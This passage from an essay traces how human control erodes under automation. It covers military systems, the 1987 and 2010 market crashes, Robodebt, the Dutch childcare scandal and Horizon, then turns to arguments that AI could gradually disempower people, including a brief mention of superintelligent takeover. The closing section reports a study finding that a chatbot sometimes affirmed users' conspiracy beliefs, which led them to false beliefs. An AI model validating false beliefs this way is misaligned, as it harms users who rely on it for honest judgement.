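Lindsay's argument explains why automated weapons fail, but it is weaker at explaining why armies would refrain from using them. The Army used the Patriot even though its crews lacked good data and had little time for judgement. Armies can also depend on many technicians, none of whom can stop a particular strike. Lindsay's suggestion that war "at machine speed" will always be ten years away looks less plausible after the campaigns of 2026, although recognising objects in images is the sort of well-defined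 task at which he expected AI to succeed.

Human control over nuclear warning persisted in the demanding sense up to 1980. Officers overruled the computers, could explain why, and changed the system afterwards. They had direct sensor data and several minutes to compare them. Presidents would have had less effective control, since launch-on-warning plans gave them full legal authority but only a few minutes to use it. The Patriot crews of 2003 kept formal control but had lost effective control, because their main check failed and the system was built for decisions within about a minute.

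Automated targeting could reduce human control or leave it intact. Choosing a building to bomb does not normally require a decision in twenty seconds, so armies that hurry their officers usually do so to strike more targets. They could give officers more time by striking fewer. The time officers spend on each proposed target and the number they reject would show whether effective control is declining, but no army is known to publish those figures.

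## Automated trading and automated public decisions since 1987

Civilian failures are easier to study than military ones because regulators and public inquiries have reconstructed several of them in detail. American exchanges had new safeguards within a year of the 1987 crash and within five weeks of the 2010 crash. Authorities in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain took four to nineteen years to put right automated or partly automated systems that wrongly treated people as debtors, frauds or thieves.

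### October 1987

In the 1980s many American pension funds bought a service called portfolio insurance, which used a computer model to calculate how much of a fund's money to keep in shares at each level of the market. The rule was to sell when prices fell. This can protect one fund as long as others are willing to buy. If many funds follow the same rule, each sale lowers the price and triggers more sales.

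The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan appointed after the crash, estimated that such models covered 60 to 90 billion dollars of shares. Under a typical model, a fund would sell more than 20 per cent of its portfolio after a 10 per cent fall. The market fell about 10 per cent between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October 1987, after bad trade figures and a bill to end tax benefits for takeovers. Even on the lower estimate, following the models meant selling at least 12 billion dollars by Friday evening, but the funds had sold less than 4 billion. Other traders could work this out, so some sold before the funds did and planned to buy back more cheaply.

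Most portfolio insurers sold index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a basket of shares. Their selling pushed futures prices in Chicago below the price of the shares. Traders called index arbitrageurs then bought the cheaper futures and sold the shares in New York through the stock exchange's automated order system, which spread the selling from Chicago to New York.

On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones index fell from nearly 2,250 to about 2,150 by 10:30 a.m., recovered briefly, and was down to 1,950 by 2 p.m. By then the order system was so slow that many arbitrageurs stopped using it. Futures lost some of their main buyers and fell far below share prices, which scared off people who might have bought shares. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes and closed at 1,738, down 508 points or 22.6 per cent.

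Computer models were only part of the cause of the 1987 crash. One group of mutual funds sold roughly 800 million dollars of shares that day to repay customers who were leaving. Lindsey and Pecora's *10 Years After* recounts that staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, thought futures and computerised trading strategies had made the fall faster and deeper but were not its sole cause. The economist Richard Roll found in 1988 that countries with computer-directed trading had not suffered worse falls than countries without it. The case that automation made the American fall more disorderly is stronger than the case that it caused the fall.

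Fund managers could also ignore their models. Portfolio insurers sold only a small fraction of what the formulas called for, which suggests that many managers did. Although each manager effectively controlled one fund's orders, nobody controlled the combined result of all the funds' orders.

### How trading halts came in

On the Tuesday, the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading at 12:15 p.m., when the Dow was close to 1,700. The Dow soon rose 125 points in 45 minutes. Futures trading resumed just after 1 p.m., and the Dow lost almost 100 points in the next half hour. A single unplanned test proves little, but it suggested that a trading halt could bring buyers back and that the effect might not last.

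After 60 days, the Task Force recommended planned trading halts, known as circuit breakers, and a single agency to coordinate rules across the markets. Wall Street traders generally thought the proposals too radical, according to the Associated Press' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988). In May 1988 a second group, made up of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the main financial regulators, proposed closing all the markets for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. This group rejected a single agency and continued to meet regularly instead. The exchanges introduced coordinated halts that October, a year after the crash.

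Critics objected that a halt traps investors who want to sell and stops others from limiting their losses. Lindsey and Pecora, who worked at the SEC, replied that some kind of halt was inevitable. The halt in 1987 was unplanned and came from jammed order systems and telephones. The New York exchange also bought more computer capacity. Investors had traded 604 million shares on Black Monday. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Circuit Breaker’ Proposed to Limit Markets’ Volatility*, the exchange could handle an estimated 400 million a day at the time and was aiming for a billion by late 1989.

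The new rule soon went out of date as the Dow rose. Its lower threshold, a fall of 250 points, was about 12 per cent of the index in 1988. Regulators later raised it to 350 points, but by 27 October 1997, when circuit breakers first stopped the whole market, that was only 4.5 per cent. Mahoney and Thelen call this drift, and the exchanges corrected it within months by switching to percentages.

### Five seconds in May 2010

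On 6 May 2010 share prices were already falling because of worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures, worth more than $4 billion, which follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about twenty minutes, while the same firm had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount.

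The rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant plenty of buyers. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 900. If high-speed firms then pass those contracts back and forth three times, the volume rises to 30,000 and the program sells 2,700, although there are no new buyers. Something like this happened at 2:45 p.m.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
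| 2:32 | The selling program starts |
| 2:40 | The Dow is down 3.9 per cent on the day |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | E-Mini futures fall about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed firms trade over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago exchange's computers pause E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45 to 2:47 | The Dow reaches its low, down 9.2 per cent |
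| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The figures for the index falls come from slides by the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC (2010). E-Mini prices fell more than 5 per cent in the four and a half minutes before the pause, according to the final official report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010). By the time of the pause, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credited the pause with giving traders time to enter or change orders, after which prices recovered. The market-wide circuit breakers were not triggered, because their first threshold was a 10 per cent fall and it did not apply after 2:30 p.m.

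When ordinary buyers and sellers of individual shares withdrew, automated orders matched with placeholder offers that dealers had never expected anyone to accept. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, including some at a cent and others at 100,000 dollars a share. The exchanges cancelled these trades but not those below the 60 per cent threshold, so an investor who had sold at 55 per cent below the earlier price had to bear the loss.

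Regulators published preliminary findings twelve days after the crash. On 10 June the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share that moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In November it banned the placeholder offers and made brokers responsible for checking automated orders before they reached an exchange. Price bands for individual shares replaced the pauses from 2013, and the thresholds for market-wide trading halts became 7, 13 and 20 per cent.

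Several events have tested these rules since. In August 2012 a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital lost about 460 million dollars in 45 minutes, and the SEC later fined the firm for inadequate checks. On 24 August 2015 the price bands stopped trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds holding many shares. In March 2020 the market-wide halts paused trading four times, and it resumed in an orderly way each time.

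Regulators were slower to establish who was responsible for the flash crash. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". In 2015, two years after the main safeguards took effect, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year, though economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

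### From the counter to the design office

Public offices can also automate decisions without anyone losing formal authority. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how this happened in two Dutch agencies.

Officials who awarded student grants once had great freedom. They knew many of the students and sometimes rang them to ask how they were doing. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department decided that a student who arrived by car could pay for his own education. From the mid-1960s computers stored the records and printed the letters. In the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each decision, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal. A 1986 law set out the assessment in enough detail for the computer to decide alone, and a person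 looked at an application only if the student objected.

Speeding fines changed in a similar way. A police officer used to be able to let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign was missing. After 1990 a camera recorded the number plate and a central office sent a fixed fine. Drivers could still appeal, but the law no longer allowed a reduction for a missing sign.

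Bovens and Zouridis call the old arrangement a street-level bureaucracy, because officials who met the public made the real decisions. It became a screen-level bureaucracy when those officials worked through forms on a computer, and then a system-level bureaucracy when the computer handled routine cases alone. Discretion moved to the system's designers, who had to decide what vague legal terms meant and which agencies' data to combine. For example, the designers of the student grant system adopted a reading of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected. Ministers and members of parliament had approved the budgets and the legal changes, but never openly debated whether they wanted the transformation.

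The change had advantages. A computer can't detect that a student came by car, and the sewing rule was unfair. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that decisions were legally better when software supported them fully. Most errors occurred when the software gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too much. Keeping a person in the process can therefore produce worse decisions than a careful official or a complete system would make.

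But the new system could be too rigid for unusual cases. Bovens and Zouridis proposed that parliament review how designers translate laws into software, that agencies publish their decision rules, and that laws include hardship clauses, which let officials depart from a rule when applying it would be plainly unjust. Their account covers only two agencies in one country, and they limit their claims to offices that process thousands of cases under detailed rules. Zouridis and Bovens (2020) extended the account to agencies that use data science to decide where to intervene.

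### Too many people to blame, or the wrong one

When designers, lawyers, managers and suppliers share discretion, it becomes hard to say who is responsible for a bad decision. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty among officials and called it the problem of many hands. He thought that individuals remain responsible for what they knew, did and failed to prevent, even if each contribution was small.

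An organisation can also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its sensors iced up, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft whose behaviour they misunderstood. Elish does not deny that the pilots made mistakes, but she objects that blaming them drew attention away from a design that left them unprepared.

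Nobody was disciplined for the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns, so those cases fit the problem of many hands better than the moral crumple zone. The three cases below include both patterns.

### Robodebt

Australia pays many benefits according to what people earn each fortnight, but its tax office records what they earn in a year. From July 2015 the government compared the two. If someone did not explain a difference, it divided the annual figure by 26, as if the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

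For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lose her job, and truthfully report no income for the other half. Averaging her annual pay of A$26,000 would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the thirteen in which she earned nothing and drew benefits. The government would then demand some of those benefits back.

Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such cases a year, often by contacting employers. By late 2016 the automated scheme was sending about 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old. The scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

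Lawyers in the social services department had warned in December 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal or change the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so most other claimants never learned of his ruling, and the right of appeal helped almost nobody except the person who had used it.

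In November 2019 the government conceded a Federal Court test case brought by Deanna Amato, a local government worker. It announced refunds of A$721 million in May 2020 and later agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation. A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in 2023 that the scheme had been "neither fair nor legal". In 2024 the public service commission found that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had left. The national anti-corruption body first declined to investigate six people Holmes referred to it, then reversed its decision in February 2025. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

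### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare in advance and checked their claims later. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the cost, the authority often demanded the whole year's allowance back. Someone who had received 10,000 euros could owe all of it because they could not account for a few hundred euros or were missing a document. From 2013 a self-learning model scored claims for risk, and the claims with the highest scores went to officials, who were not told what had produced the scores. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

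Parents had to prove they were entitled to the money, sometimes without being told which document was missing. Officials classified many of them as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary repayment plan. Families lost homes and jobs. By 2025 about 70,000 parents had applied for redress, and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

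Automation was only part of the problem. Officials used the model to help select whom to check, but people chose to demand full repayment, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld that reading of the law for years, until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed parliament, ministers, officials and judges, a clear example of the problem of many hands. Parliament did not add a hardship clause to the law until 2020, eighteen years after Bovens and Zouridis had recommended this kind of clause.

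The minister responsible resigned in December 2019 and the whole government resigned in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election two months later and led the next government. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined it millions of euros, but the money stayed within the state. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser who had recommended compensation in a March 2017 memo, became the minister in charge of redress in December 2024. Recognised victims receive at least 30,000 euros, and in 2025 the government aimed to complete redress by the end of 2027.

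### Horizon

From 1999 the British Post Office equipped thousands of branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied by a company that became part of Fujitsu. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches. When faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing, the Post Office told them to pay the difference with their own money. It dismissed many and prosecuted hundreds for theft, fraud or false accounting.

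The law made it hard for sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Until 2000, English prosecutors had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament then removed this requirement, and courts presumed that a computer was reliable unless someone produced evidence that it was not. The sub-postmasters could rarely get such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known faults. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, repeatedly rang the Post Office's helpline about his shortfalls. In 2007 a court ordered him to repay about £26,000, and legal costs of more than £300,000 bankrupted him.

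The sub-postmasters are the clearest example of a moral crumple zone in the three cases. They operated the terminals, so they looked responsible for the figures, but engineers at Fujitsu could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmasters knowing. Elish's idea fits the benefit claimants in Australia and the Netherlands less well because they did not operate the systems, although they were also held liable for errors they could not have prevented.

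About 1,000 people were convicted on the basis of Horizon evidence. In December 2019 the High Court ruled for 555 sub-postmasters, and the judge compared the Post Office's faith in the system to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The sub-postmasters settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs. Parliament quashed most of the convictions in May 2024. In July 2025 Wyn Williams, the retired judge leading the public inquiry, published the first volume of its report. He estimated that about 10,000 people were eligible for redress and recorded that at least thirteen people may have killed themselves. By June 2025 the government and the Post Office had paid just over £1 billion to more than 7,300 claimants. Paula Vennells, a former chief executive, lost an honour in 2024, but no executive or engineer had been convicted by the end of 2025. Police were waiting for the inquiry's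 final report before sending files to prosecutors.

### Three timelines

The numbers in brackets are years after the first harm.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | July 2015 | 2005 | 2000 |
| First known internal warning | December 2014 (half a year before) | March 2017 (12) | 1998 (2 years before) |
| Public exposure | December 2016 (1½) | August 2017 (12) | May 2009 (9) |
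| Official admission | May 2020 (5) | June 2019 (14) | December 2019 (19) |
| Main legal remedy | Federal Court orders, November 2019 (4) | Council of State ruling, October 2019 (14) | High Court judgment, December 2019 (19) |
| From exposure to legal remedy | 3 years | 2 years | 10½ years |

Some of these dates are debatable. The Dutch compensation scheme covers allowances from 2005, but the group investigation that exposed the scandal began in 2014, and counting from then gives a delay of five years. For Horizon, someone who had been convicted might reasonably count the Act of 2024 as the main remedy. Redress was unfinished in all three cases at the start of 2026.

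Insiders in Australia and Britain warned of problems before anyone was harmed. A Fujitsu task force criticised Horizon's code in 1998, and the Australian lawyers gave their warning seven months before the first debts. The people who received these warnings could have acted on them, so a loss of effective control to a machine does not fully explain the later harm.

### Why did markets recover faster?

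One explanation is that how quickly societies respond depends on who is harmed and how visibly. The crash of 1987 wiped out about a trillion dollars of share value in four trading days, much of it belonging to large institutions, and anyone could watch it happen. Benefit claimants who were wrongly charged with debts received letters at home. Many sub-postmasters recalled the Post Office telling them that nobody else had the same problem.

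Horizon provides good evidence that visibility matters. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, and the High Court ruled in 2019, but most convictions still stood at the end of 2023. In the first week of January 2024, ITV broadcast a four-part drama about the case. On 10 January, the prime minister promised a law to clear those convicted. The main facts had been public for years, but many more people now knew and cared about them.

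Heavy newspaper and television coverage of Robodebt from the end of 2016 did not end the scheme quickly; it continued for almost three more years. Social standing does not explain the differences between the scandals either, since sub-postmasters were often respected figures in their villages, yet they waited longest. In the markets, too, problems that investors could not see took a long time to fix. In January 1988 the Task Force asked for records that would show who was behind each trade. The SEC ordered a full system only in 2012, after its staff had spent nearly five months reconstructing one afternoon of trading, and firms began reporting to it in 2020.

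A better explanation is that the response depends on who bears the cost while a system is broken and who would have to pay to fix it. Exchanges lose business when investors stop trusting prices, much as the Western Railroad lost passengers after its collision in 1841. A trading halt also costs little, and exchanges can introduce one without anyone admitting fault. The Australian government expected its scheme to save more than A$1 billion, and the Post Office collected money from the people it wrongly accused. Both would have to repay that money if they admitted the error. Similarly, American courts had for two generations allowed railroads to leave injured workers with the cost of accidents.

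The investigators' independence also mattered. The SEC and the CFTC had not written the selling program of 2010, so they could investigate it without exposing mistakes of their own. The Post Office, by contrast, was the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor. These explanations overlap, and five cases are too few to separate them.

Market authorities also took on an easier task than the public offices did. They restored effective control by limiting what the machines could do, but they returned little of the money investors had lost and spent years looking for someone to hold accountable. The public offices had to establish that a particular person had owed nothing or stolen nothing, often long after the records had disappeared. Courts eventually did this, as the persistence hypothesis would predict, but by then most of the victims had spent years under the conditions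 the gradual-loss hypothesis describes. The British legal presumption that computers are reliable, which had helped to cause the Horizon scandal, was still in place in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing it. The High Court had found more than five years earlier that Horizon was not reliable.

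## The case for gradual loss of human influence, from oil states to AI

Robodebt and Horizon each harmed people who dealt with a single public body, in countries whose governments still needed most people's work and taxes. According to the broader gradual-loss hypothesis, people could lose influence over whole economies and governments once AI makes them no longer needed. No country has yet replaced most of its workers with machines, so defenders of the hypothesis usually look to governments that can do without their people's work because they are funded mainly by oil.

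### Governments that live on oil

A rentier state gets most of its income from natural resources rather than from taxing its people's work. Pumping oil takes few workers, and a ruler with enough oil money can leave people untaxed, buy their support with jobs and subsidies, and pay police and soldiers to suppress anyone who still objects. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, ranks the states that relied most on oil in the mid-1990s, when fuel exports were worth 46 per cent of the economy in Kuwait and 34 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

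Some of the case studies Ross reviews fit the theory well. Jill Crystal found that the governments of Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to local merchants after oil was discovered. Laurie Brand found that in Jordan, which relied partly on foreign aid, pressure for political representation grew in the 1980s, when aid and the money Jordanians sent home from abroad both fell. But John Waterbury saw little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that rulers account for their spending. Heavy taxes had caused revolts there, especially in the countryside, but had not created pressure for democracy.

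Ross then tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored how democratic each government was from 0 to 10, and asked whether fuel exports as a share of the economy predicted the score five years later. He controlled for the earlier score, income, the Muslim share of the population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. He estimated that a state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait would lose 1.5 points because of its oil alone.

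Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other farm exports did not. This supports the dependence argument, because farming employs many more people than drilling for the same export income. However, crop income goes mostly to private owners, while governments collect much of the oil income, so the contrast doesn't show whether the number of workers or who receives the money matters.

The predicted damage was much greater in poor countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that begins to export oil worth $10 billion a year. At an income of $800 a head, it would lose 0.93 points, but at $8,000 it would lose only 0.16. Most of the countries that build the most advanced AI are far richer than that, which suggests they would lose less if AI income has the same effect as oil income.

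Ross also tested how oil has this effect. When he controlled for the share of revenue each government raised from taxes on incomes, profits and sales, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17 per cent. Controlling for government consumption reduced it by 7 per cent, and controlling for military spending reduced it by 6 per cent. He admits these tests are crude, but they suggest that freedom from taxation, the link closest to the dependence argument, explains perhaps a sixth of the effect, so oil may harm democracy mostly in other ways.

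### Two centuries of data

States with oil differ from other states in many ways besides oil. The Al Sabah family, for instance, ruled Kuwait long before anyone drilled there. One remedy is to compare each country only with itself over time. When Ross did this, he reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made such comparisons in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data on up to 168 countries, going back to 1800, to see how each country was governed before it had oil income. They found that reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more authoritarian in the long run, and if anything made them slightly more democratic. They also warned against reading too much into oil's share of an economy. That share can be large because bad government has kept other industries small, in which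 case the authoritarian rule came first.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, replied using the same data. They conceded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but found that since about 1980 oil has been a clear obstacle to democratic transitions. They attribute the difference to who received the money. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries until governments there gained control of it in the 1970s. A study that assumes a constant relationship between oil and democracy over 200 years would miss this change.

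Many countries have gaps in their statistics, and most studies drop the years with gaps. In 2017 the political scientist Ranjit Lall instead filled them with several sets of plausible values. Like Andersen and Ross, he found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy, but only after governments had nationalised their oil industries.

The evidence since 1980 favours the view that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. It is much less clear whether oil destroys established democracies, which is the outcome people fear from AI. Venezuela remained a democracy for about forty years after 1958 while relying largely on oil, and then became authoritarian under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro. Thad Dunning argued in 2008 that oil can even protect democracy in very unequal countries, because the rich have less to fear from voters who can spend oil money instead of taxing them.

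Norway is the standard counterexample. Companies found its first large oil field in 1969, long after parliament gained control of the government in 1884 and nearly all men gained the vote in 1898. The usual explanation is that strong institutions were already in place to manage the money. The state saves most of its oil income in a fund and limits how much of the fund it spends each year.

But Norway has never stopped depending on its workers. Fuel exports were worth 13 per cent of its economy in 1995, less than a third of Kuwait's share, and Norwegians pay some of the highest taxes in the world. Norway shows that a democracy can become rich from oil and stay a democracy, but not how well its parliament would serve people whose work the state no longer needed.

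### The "intelligence curse"

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine applied the comparison to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays published in 2025. Oil states can get rich without investing in their people, so many of them neglect schools and other industries. Drago and Laine think AI that can do most jobs would give firms and governments everywhere a similar incentive to invest in chips and power stations instead of people. They expect firms to stop hiring junior staff, then automate more senior jobs. They want governments to strengthen democratic institutions in advance, and developers to build AI that makes ordinary workers more useful instead of replacing them.

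A toy example shows how people could lose their bargaining power. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, and its people demand concessions that would cost 6 a year. If it refuses, they will hold a three-month general strike every year, which would cut the revenue from their work by a quarter. A government that cares only about money compares the cost of the concessions with the revenue it would lose to the strike.

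| Share of revenue from people's work | Yearly loss from the strike | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 15 | Concede |
| 40% | 10 | Concede |
| 24% | 6 | Either |
| 10% | 2.5 | Refuse |

Between 60 and 24 per cent, people lose most of their leverage without noticing any change, because the government keeps conceding. Below 24 per cent, it can stop conceding, so a slow decline in how much a government needs people could lead to a sudden change in how it treats them.

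Small changes to the example reverse the result. For example, the share might fall to 10 per cent because AI income raises total revenue to 600, while people's work still brings in 60. The strike would then cost 15, as before, so conceding would still be cheaper. But 15 would be only 2.5 per cent of the budget, so the government might prefer to wait the strike out.

Alternatively, total revenue might stay at 100, with only 10 coming from people's work, but the strikers might include staff at power stations and data centres. If they could also stop half of the AI income, the strike would cost 13.75. Something like this happened in Iran. The shah had oil money and a large army, but strikes by oil workers in late 1978 cut off most of his exports, and in February 1979 the army stopped defending his government. A few workers can have great leverage when a government's income depends on them, so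 labour's share of revenue alone is a poor measure of it.

The example also leaves out elections. A government that can withstand a strike may still be voted out, provided it holds fair elections and leaves when it loses.

### How people could lose influence without anyone taking it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people lose influence because firms, officials and customers each do what is convenient or profitable, even if no ruler makes this calculation. Their premise is that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because they cannot run without human work and thought. If AI takes over that work, these systems may keep running but drift away from what people want.

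The economy is the clearest case. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and for over a century about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to pay for labour. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If AI does the work, wages shrink, and people lose influence as customers as well as workers. Firms may then earn more by supplying one another's AI systems than by supplying people.

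Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms might adopt AI even if most people disliked the result. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to a faster rival. Copying an AI system is much cheaper than training another expert. Employers must pay social contributions and follow safety rules for staff, but have few such obligations for software. Students and firms may also stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to replace it, which makes replacement more likely.

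The paper's argument about culture is more speculative. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, a harmful idea could spread without healthy human followers. The paper's example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, newspapers reported on them, the texts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could easily imitate Sydney. But people did most of the spreading and little harm followed, so the episode shows only that AI output can feed back into AI training.

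States rely on people to pay taxes, serve as police and soldiers, and apply the law day to day. AI could provide the revenue and do much of the policing, which would also remove police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order. It could help draft and interpret laws, until hardly anyone could follow the law without AI. Politicians would still vote on bills, but they might depend on AI systems to understand what a bill would do. They would then have formal control but little effective control, much like the Dutch student grant officials of the early 1980s.

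Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another moves the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would depend more on the government, while the government would depend less on their taxes and so have less need for their cooperation. Firms that profit from AI could also spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. If the state regulated what AI systems may publish in order to protect culture, it would gain power over what people read.

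Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but control less and less of what happens. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce more art and reach wider audiences than before but have little influence over the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The first outcome seems a good deal more likely, since governments could tax these businesses or ration resources long before people went hungry. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a government that no longer needed people might not act.

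Owning shares in AI companies may not reliably protect people either. Beren Millidge gives the example of the English landed aristocracy, which owned much of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But this decline took about a century and most landowners remained comfortable, so it illustrates relative disempowerment better than anything worse.

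The weakest part of the argument is the claim that being needed may protect people more than votes and laws do. Kulveit and colleagues say the importance of being needed is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society in which people aren't needed. That may be true, but it also means nobody has been able to test the claim. Kulveit and colleagues do suggest some useful measurements, such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. A steady change in these figures, together with fewer cases of people overruling the systems, would be much better evidence than the comparison with oil.

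### Accumulated harms and the advantages of democracy

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In the second, AI causes many smaller harms that weaken economic and political structures until a further event sets off a collapse from which society can't recover. That event might be an election dispute or a cyberattack that a healthy society would survive. Kulveit and colleagues quote her account, but their scenario requires no such event, because everything in it can appear to go well.

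If Kasirzadeh is right, historians might mistake a gradual loss for a sudden break, because they would see the collapse in the records but perhaps not the years in which institutions became less able to cope. This makes her account hard to test before the collapse, unless someone measures how well institutions recover from smaller shocks.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, asks why rulers ever shared power and whether AI would remove their reasons. His literature review finds three explanations for the rise of modern democracy: economic growth that reduced inequality, the need for large armies, and the growing value of educated workers. It gives three more for democracy's survival. Democracies seem to grow faster, win more of their wars and make better use of information. He cites an estimate that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 per cent.

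These advantages would matter even if no ruler cared about rights, because countries without the advantages would fall behind. AI could reduce them by doing research for any government that could afford it and by helping autocrats process information that frightened officials now keep from them. Von Knebel concludes that the greatest threats are large-scale automation of work and rising inequality, and that automated armies and cheaper repression would make matters worse.

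His review probably underestimates fear. He leaves out revolutions and studies only changes that rulers began or helped along, which makes rulers' own interests look more important. He doubts that fear of being overthrown was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are not more democratic. But the rioters of 1830 had little need for guns, because they frightened English voters with fire and crowds. He also cites Acemoglu and Robinson's view that elites in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden extended the vote to prevent unrest. If fear mattered as much as they think, automated surveillance and policing might endanger democracy more than the loss of jobs would.

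Von Knebel also reports that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023. Their governments still needed workers and taxpayers, so this dependence was evidently not enough to protect people's political rights.

Political persuasion can be automated without replacing workers. The historian Jill Lepore's 2024 *New Yorker* essay *The Artificial State* takes its title from her name for the digital systems that campaigns and companies use to organise and automate political debate. Under such systems, citizens still vote, but they encounter politics mostly through messages tested on people like them. Her book *If Then* (2020) traces these methods to the Simulmatics Corporation, which sorted American voters into 480 types and sold John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign simulations of how they would react.

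Lepore's history shows how old this kind of automation is, and it also gives a reason for caution about claims of its power. Simulmatics boasted that it had helped to elect Kennedy, but there is little evidence that it changed the result, and the company was bankrupt by 1970. Firms that sell persuasion have a motive to exaggerate how well it works, and critics sometimes believe their claims.

### What people hand over to chatbots

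Until recently, most of the argument about AI and human influence relied on analogy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for direct evidence in 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They searched for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

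AI models analysed the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe, and checked for signs that harm had already occurred. The most common problem rated severe was the potential for false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, the chatbot told users they were right to believe that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them.

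Actual harm seemed rarer. About 0.048 per cent of conversations showed that a user had adopted a false belief, and 0.018 per cent that a user had acted against their values. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot had drafted and immediately regretted it. These rates are probably underestimates, because a user who regrets an action may never return to say so. Even a small rate can affect many people, since a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

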